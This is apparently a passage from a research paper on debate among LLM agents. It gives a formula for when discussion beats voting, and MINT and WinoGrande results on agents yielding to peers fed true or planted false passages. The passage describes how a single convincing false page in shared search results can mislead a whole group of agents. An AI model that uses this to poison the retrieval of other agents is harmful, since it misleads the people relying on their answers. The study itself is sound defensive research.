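Suppose three agents are split two to one on a yes-or-no question. Let $w$ be the probability that the dissenter is right, $t$ the probability that a right dissenter wins the vote after discussion, and $f$ the probability that a wrong one does. Compared with voting at once, discussion changes the expected accuracy by

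$$wt - (1-w)f$$

If the agents can't tell whether a dissenter is right, then $t = f$ and discussion helps only when the dissenter is more likely to be right than wrong. This fits the results with one and two misled agents. When one agent is misled, the dissenter is usually wrong, so persuading the others does harm. When two are misled, the dissenter is usually the agent that wasn't, and the majority should yield.

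More stubborn agents would lower both $t$, the chance that a right dissenter wins, and $f$, the chance that a wrong one does. This would protect the group from a single false source but make a mostly misled group harder to correct, and debate would be pointless if agents never changed their answers. Debate helps in both situations only if $t$ is well above $f$. In He and colleagues' split debates, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a right dissenter would need to be three times as likely to win as a wrong one for discussion to break even.

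The MINT experiment suggests that agents can make this distinction to some extent. On WinoGrande, when one agent had received a true passage and gave the right answer, peers that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 54% to 76% of cases. They adopted a misled agent's answer in 18% to 28% of cases. The comparison is rough because the first range comes from 17 to 57 disagreements per model and a different selection of questions.

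Becker and colleagues also report that one correctly informed agent on WinoGrande produced 48% to 81% of the gain from three informed agents, while one misled agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from three misled ones. The two effects were about the same size, since one informed agent raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points and one misled agent lowered it by 4 to 6. The percentages differ because three informed agents raised accuracy by only 5 to 8 points, while three misled ones lowered it by 17 to 23, so they don't show that truth spreads better than falsehood.

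How readily agents should yield to each other therefore depends on how false information reaches them. If each agent reads a different document, a single false page misleads only one of them, and other methods rarely do better than a vote on the answers they give before seeing each other's. If they all read the same search results, one convincing false page can mislead the whole group. A vote then offers no protection, and on the MINT questions even debate left the agents far less accurate than an agent that had never seen the page.
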